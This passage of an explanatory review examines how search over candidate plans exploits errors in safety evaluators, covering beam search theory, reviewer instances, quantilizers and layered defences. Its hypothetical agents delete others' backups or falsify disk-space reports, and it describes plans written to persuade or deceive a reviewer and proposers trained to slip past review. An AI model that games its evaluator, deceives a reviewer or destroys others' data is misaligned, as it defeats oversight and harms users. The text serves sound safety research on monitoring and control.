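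Khattar and colleagues found that this method worked well on difficult tasks near human hands. With the strong-arm fault and 75 candidates, violations fell to 4%, compared with 18% for best-of-N with the original weights. But the method did not consistently improve on softer selection with the original weights. In cases not used for fitting, violations fell from 5.4% to 4.4% for the strong arm but rose from 3.2% to 5.1% for the weak arm. For errors in object position, they rose from 8.5% to 9.2%, even though the fitting had used the same cases.

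The weights fitted under errors in object position partly explain this failure. The safety weight was exactly zero, so the robot chose movements on task progress alone. A plausible reason is that the errors made the safety predictions almost useless, so ignoring them was the best way to raise the average reward. When an evaluator can't detect danger, fitting the weights to average reward can remove the safety term. A developer could forbid a zero weight, but this would not improve the predictions.

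LARA calibrates a safety penalty from data, but if its cost model gives an unsafe answer a cost of zero, no penalty weight will lower that answer's score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* also says the limit on average cost is exact only for methods that sample whole responses. For methods that steer generation one token at a time, the penalty is a heuristic.

### Searches that prune as they go

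Wachi and colleagues' theory assumes that the $N$ samples are independent and that the system filters them once. It does not cover beam search, Monte Carlo tree search or agents that revise their plans, where the scores at one step determine what the proposer writes next. Wachi and colleagues suspect that this could amplify a filter's errors more strongly, but they don't claim to have shown it.

A literature search found theory for step-by-step search with an imperfect evaluator, but only for correctness. The closest work, *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026), analyses a search guided by a noisy PRM. A partial solution is viable if it can still lead to the correct answer. The search fails if, at any step, non-viable candidates score high enough by chance to push out all the viable ones. This takes only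 one such candidate with a beam of one, but at least $w$ with a beam of $w$, so a wider beam reduces the problem without removing it.

The risk of dropping every viable branch builds up with depth, because the search can't recover once it has done so. If that risk is 5% at each of ten steps, the search has a 60% chance of still having a viable branch at the end. Sampling more candidates per step makes it more likely that at least one is viable, but it also adds non-viable candidates that might score highly by chance. Joo and Klabjan expect Monte Carlo tree search to help only to the extent that it makes the estimates more accurate, but they don't analyse it in detail.

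Joo and Klabjan's result carries over to safety fairly naturally if "viable" means that a branch contains no irreversible harm. However, their analysis treats much of the evaluator's error as independent random noise, whereas a safety evaluator that doesn't recognise a hazard would probably miss it in every branch where it appears. Their remedy for such shared errors is to keep a varied set of branches rather than several similar ones with high scores, which improved PRM-guided search in mathematics by 17% to 35% on average.

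Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derive a limit on how many candidates a beam search can usefully compare at one step:

$$\hat n = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true quality gap between a correct candidate and the incorrect ones, and $\sigma$ is the size of the evaluator's random error. The limit is between two and three candidates if the gap equals the error, and about 91 if the gap is three times the error. A more accurate evaluator raises the limit very quickly. The formula assumes that $\Delta$ is positive. In a safety version, $\Delta$ would be the lead that the score is meant to give a safe candidate over an unsafe one. If the unsafe candidate is better at the task, a task-only score gives the safe one no lead.

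One experiment compared beam widths from one to four on 5,975 reasoning questions. When the evaluator was perplexity, a measure of how predictable a model finds its own text, widening the beam to four lowered Llama's accuracy by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9, and made no difference to Qwen's. With a Math-Shepherd process reward model as the evaluator, accuracy rose by 3.4 to 8.9 points for all three. As in Wachi and colleagues' experiment, changing the evaluator reversed the effect of a larger search, here for Llama and Mistral. But the evaluator in a beam search also decides which branches the proposer continues, so changing it changes the candidates as well as their ranking, and this experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

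Even an evaluator with no random error can mislead a beam search. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives an example where the evaluator scores a partial answer by averaging over its possible continuations, which is close to how developers compute automatic PRM labels. By halfway through an answer of $H$ steps, the search has dropped every branch with the right first step unless its beam is wider than $2^{H/2-1}$, which is 512 branches for a 20-step answer.

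*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a guarantee for a filtered beam search that does not need an accurate reward model. The search finally returns the surviving answer with the highest estimated probability under the proposer. This avoids the reward model's errors in the final choice, but the guarantee is about finding a probable answer, so the search's safety depends on which answers the proposer assigns high probability.

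Experiments on tree search with a safety score are also scarce. Qiu and colleagues found tree search weaker than best-of-N, mainly because of the overhead of calling the evaluator so often. But their evaluator scored only safety, so the search had no reward ranking that could favour unsafe candidates the evaluator missed.

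## Should safety sit in the proposer, the evaluator or both?

Researchers disagree about how much of a system's safety should depend on the evaluator, because a larger search can find more of the evaluator's mistakes. Many of their arguments concern systems far more capable than current ones, so their premises need checking against the searches developers run now.

### The case against trusting a grader

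Some AI safety researchers argue against any design in which one part of a system invents plans and aims for the highest possible grade from another part. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Every grader that people know how to build gives some bad plans a high grade.
2. The more plans a search considers, the more likely it is to reach one of these.
3. A search returns the plan with the highest grade, so a bad plan with a large enough error beats good plans that the grader judged accurately.
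4. A strong enough search over a wide enough range of plans will therefore return a plan that exploits the grader, whatever the designer wanted the grades to measure.

The argument also applies to errors that aren't random. A plan is usually text, so a long enough plan might contain an argument that persuades a human or a language model to approve it. A smarter evaluator may not help. Checking a plan is usually easier than writing one, but that advantage can disappear when the plan is written to deceive the evaluator, using knowledge of how it works.

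There is good empirical evidence that graders make such errors. Whether a given search reaches them is also an empirical question, and the answer depends on the proposer. In best-of-N with a fixed proposer, the proposer doesn't adapt to the grader, so the ranking picks up the grader's mistakes only when candidates happen to trigger them. If one candidate in a million triggers a particular error, a search over 64 candidates will encounter it about 0.006% of the time. The researchers who make the argument accept that choosing the best-sounding of a few plans is usually harmless.

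The risk grows when the evaluator's scores feed back into the proposer. According to *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, a main system is more likely to exploit a helper model if it trains on the helper's output, and less likely if its goal is largely independent of that output. STAIR and ENVS train the proposer on branches that their evaluators scored highly, so by this reasoning they are at greater risk than a search that doesn't train the proposer. An agent that sees which tests failed and then resubmits its work gets similar information within a single task.

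The proposed alternative is a system whose goal is a good result rather than a high grade. But developers would have to train that system, probably with human ratings or reward models, and errors in those could end up in its goals. Defenders reply that such a system might still make mistakes but would have no reason to look for ways to fool itself. That is a fair point about the proposer, but a search built around it would still favor proposals that the evaluator mistakenly scores too high.

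### Why a model might judge plans it did not write

In *Internal independent review for language model agent*, Herd (2023) proposes that a fresh instance of the language model, started without the earlier conversation, review each plan before the agent acts on it. He gives several reasons to expect this to help.

A new instance reviewing the plan has not followed the reasoning that produced it, so it is less likely to repeat a mistake in that reasoning. The proposer looks for a way to reach the goal, while the reviewer looks for the plan's worst possible side effect or the ways it could fail. Further instances could estimate how likely each failure is, and a program could average their estimates. If the danger exceeds a limit, the agent revises the plan or asks a human. An instance trying to do harm would have to outsmart all the others. The review should also take little extra work to adopt,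 because developers already want to check whether a plan will work.

Herd points to Tree of Thoughts, a system in which GPT-4 proposes partial solutions, rates them and drops the weak ones. It raised GPT-4's success on the game of 24, a number puzzle, from 4% to 74%. A model can therefore sometimes recognise a good step that it rarely finds in a single attempt. But a bad step in arithmetic soon leads to a dead end, so this result is weaker evidence that the model would notice that a backup directory belongs to someone else.

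Herd's other premises are also empirical. Instances of the same model may still share blind spots. He argues that nothing pushes the agent to deceive its reviewer if developers don't train it further with reinforcement learning, but that kind of training has since become central to reasoning models. He acknowledges that a plan can contain phrases that sway the reviewer, such as a claim that the plan is very safe, and that developers will be tempted to trim a review that costs too much or vetoes too many plans. He concludes that internal review alone is not reliable enough for an agent to run autonomously.

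How much a reviewer reduces risk also depends on what the agent does after a veto. Suppose every plan that the proposer writes for a task deletes a colleague's backups, and the reviewer catches 95% of them. If the agent stops at the first veto and asks a human, a harmful plan goes ahead 5% of the time. If it keeps submitting new plans until one passes, the reviewer becomes a filter in a best-of-N search, and the chance that a harmful plan goes ahead rises to 40% within ten attempts and 64% within twenty.

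In a later post, *System 2 alignment*, Herd calls his 2023 picture somewhat out of date because it assumed that developers would script the reviews around the model, whereas they could now train a model to review its own decisions. He still sees value in a separate instance that checks every tool call, and every change to the agent's goals or memory, before it takes effect. This reviewer judges the action, so it can help even if the agent's written reasoning doesn't reflect why it acted.

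### Limiting how hard the search selects

Another response is to accept that the evaluator has errors and limit how much the search can exploit them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) introduces Jessica Taylor's version of this idea, the quantilizer, which she presented at a workshop in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of some trusted distribution, and samples one of those actions in proportion to its probability in that distribution. In a language-model search, the trusted distribution would be the proposer's own output.

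Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the proposer writes plan $a$, and let $h(a)$ be the harm the plan does, which is never negative. The kept plans have a total probability of $q$, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by $q$ to make them add up to 1. It gives every other plan a probability of zero. No plan's probability $Q(a)$ can therefore exceed $p(a)/q$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h] = \sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,h(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_p[h]}{q}$$

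where $\mathbb{E}_Q[h]$ is the expected harm of the quantilizer's choice and $\mathbb{E}_p[h]$ is the expected harm of a single sample from the proposer. With $q$ = 10%, the expected harm is at most ten times the proposer's.

Suppose 1% of the disk-space agent's plans delete other people's files. In the worst case, the evaluator ranks all of these plans in the top tenth, where they make up one plan in ten, so the quantilizer picks one 10% of the time. If the evaluator's ranking doesn't depend on who owns the files, the rate stays at 1%.

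The bound holds for every kind of harm, including kinds that nobody thought to list. Any method with this guarantee must keep each plan's probability to at most $1/q$ times its original value, because if one plan's probability rose further and all the harm lay in that plan, the expected harm would exceed the bound. Among methods that meet this condition, the quantilizer gets the highest expected score.

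Best-of-N has a similar bound. It can return a plan only if the plan appears among the $N$ samples, which happens with probability at most $N\,p(a)$, so the expected harm is at most $N$ times the proposer's. According to a comment on the introductory post *Explained simply quantilizers*, best-of-N is almost as good as a true quantilizer and simpler to build. But the two diverge as the sample grows. In the earlier example, 2% of candidates falsify the disk report and outscore everything else. Best-of-10 returns one of these 18% of the time, and best-of-100 does so 87% of the time. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top tenth returns one about 20% of the time with either a hundred samples or a thousand.

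The quantilizer weights plans by the proposer's probabilities, so thousands of trivial variations on a single dangerous plan can't together weigh more than the total probability the proposer gives them. One reader of that post worried that a clever system could fill the top tenth with such variations, which would work if the quantilizer counted plans equally.

The guarantee depends on how often the proposer itself fails. *When to use quantilization* assumes that people may forget to penalise some failures but should not forget those they often commit themselves. Insecure code breaks this assumption. If 10% of the proposer's programs have a security hole, a bound of ten times that rate is 100%, which is no limit. The bound also ignores benefits. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value, because the selection may keep the risks but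 lose the gains that justified them.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* doubts that quantilizing helps language models much. Prompting a model to write as a good and capable person gives a plausible base distribution, but the model may write as someone who only believes they are good. Asking for more capability, or selecting harder, moves the output further from ordinary human behaviour, and may lead to text in which the model plays a deceptive AI posing as an expert. Selecting the top thousandth also takes about a thousand samples per answer, and the post suggests that training larger models for longer would probably give more ability for the same money. A commenter replies that quantilizers were only meant to be safer than systems that optimise without one, not to make a generative model safer.

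### The case for a safe proposer

The argument for putting safety in the proposer is that a search can't return an unsafe candidate the proposer never writes. This is guaranteed for best-of-N, which returns one of the proposer's own candidates, but not for systems that merge drafts into a new answer or, like AFlow, rewrite the proposer's instructions as they search.

How often a real proposer writes unsafe candidates has to be measured. By the best-of-N bound, to keep the unsafe share of returned answers below 1% with 64 samples and no help from the evaluator, the proposer must write an unsafe candidate less than once in 6,400 attempts. To be 95% confident of that rate, a tester would need about 19,000 samples with no unsafe ones, and the result would cover only the kinds of request tested. Changes to the software around a model can also change its refusal rate a lot, as in the experiment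 that added an agent's earlier programming notes to its prompt.

This position is harder to defend for long chains of steps. Suppose a server keeps ten old snapshots of a database, and a plan has ten steps. At each step, the proposer is equally likely to suggest deleting a snapshot or compressing a log file. Deleting one snapshot is harmless while others remain, but deleting all ten leaves no way to restore the data. The evaluator scores deletion higher because it frees more space.

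| How the system chooses | Chance that all ten snapshots are deleted |
|---|---|
| One plan from the proposer | 0.1% |
| Random pick from the top half of complete plans | 0.2% |
| Best of 4 complete plans | 0.4% |
| Best of 4 candidates at every step | 52% |
| Random pick from the top half at every step | 100% |

Best-of-4 has the proposer write 40 steps whether it chooses among complete plans or single steps, yet the results differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Choosing at every step multiplies the bounds. With $q$ = 50%, the limit is twice the proposer's rate for one choice among complete plans and $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times that rate for ten separate choices. The proposer's rate was 1 in 1,024, so the search reaches certainty. MIRI describes this weakness when it notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. At $q$ = 10%, ten separate choices raise the limit from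 ten to ten billion times the proposer's rate.

A defender of the safe proposer can answer that the last deletion isn't harmless once nine snapshots are gone, and that a good proposer would know this. If the proposer wrote the final deletion only 1% of the time, the best-of-4 search would delete everything in about 2% of runs instead of 52%. But the proposer would have to see the earlier steps and understand their combined effect, and an agent that divides a task among several instances may give each one only part of it. A fresh reviewer has the same problem unless it gets the full history along with the next step, so a reviewer with the independence that Herd values can lack the context it needs.

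### Using both

Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog carries an essay that compares safeguards to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. It argues for building many largely independent lines of defence, so that developers can catch and correct a misaligned model even if they can't prevent one. For a best-of-N search with a safety filter, a simple bound shows how the defences combine:

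$$P(\text{unsafe answer}) \le N\,u\,m$$

Here $u$ is the share of the proposer's candidates that are unsafe, and $m$ is the share of those that the reviewer misses. The search can return an unsafe answer only if at least one of its $N$ candidates is unsafe and passes the review. A safer proposer lowers $u$, a better reviewer lowers $m$, and a smaller search lowers $N$.

Suppose the proposer writes one unsafe plan in 1,000, and the reviewer misses 5% of unsafe plans in an ordinary test. With 64 samples, the bound is 0.32%. If the reviewer shares the proposer's blind spots and misses 80% of its unsafe plans, the bound is 5.1%, sixteen times higher. Developers therefore have to measure the miss rate $m$ on the proposer's own unsafe plans. The miss rate can also rise if they train the proposer on plans that passed the review, since that rewards unsafe plans the reviewer misses.

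The case for adding a reviewer is strong when the proposer is fixed and only sometimes writes a bad plan, provided that the search doesn't also rank the plans that pass by the reviewer's score. Ranking by that score would favour the plans that the reviewer overrates most. Critics object that a system with a reviewer works against itself, because one part is meant to get plans approved and the other to reject bad ones. That objection applies more to a proposer trained to pass the review than to a fixed one.

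Herd raises a practical concern about combining the two. A model that seldom proposes harmful actions leaves less for a review to catch, so developers have less reason to build a review. They may not find out how much they needed it until the proposer meets a situation that its training didn't cover.

Some training methods build the review into the proposer. In December 2024, OpenAI announced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about a written set of rules before it answers. *System 2 alignment* describes an example in which a user hid a forbidden request in a cipher, and the model recognised it as forbidden while working through the text. This training can lower $u$ without a second model, but it does not catch problems that the model itself fails to recognise.
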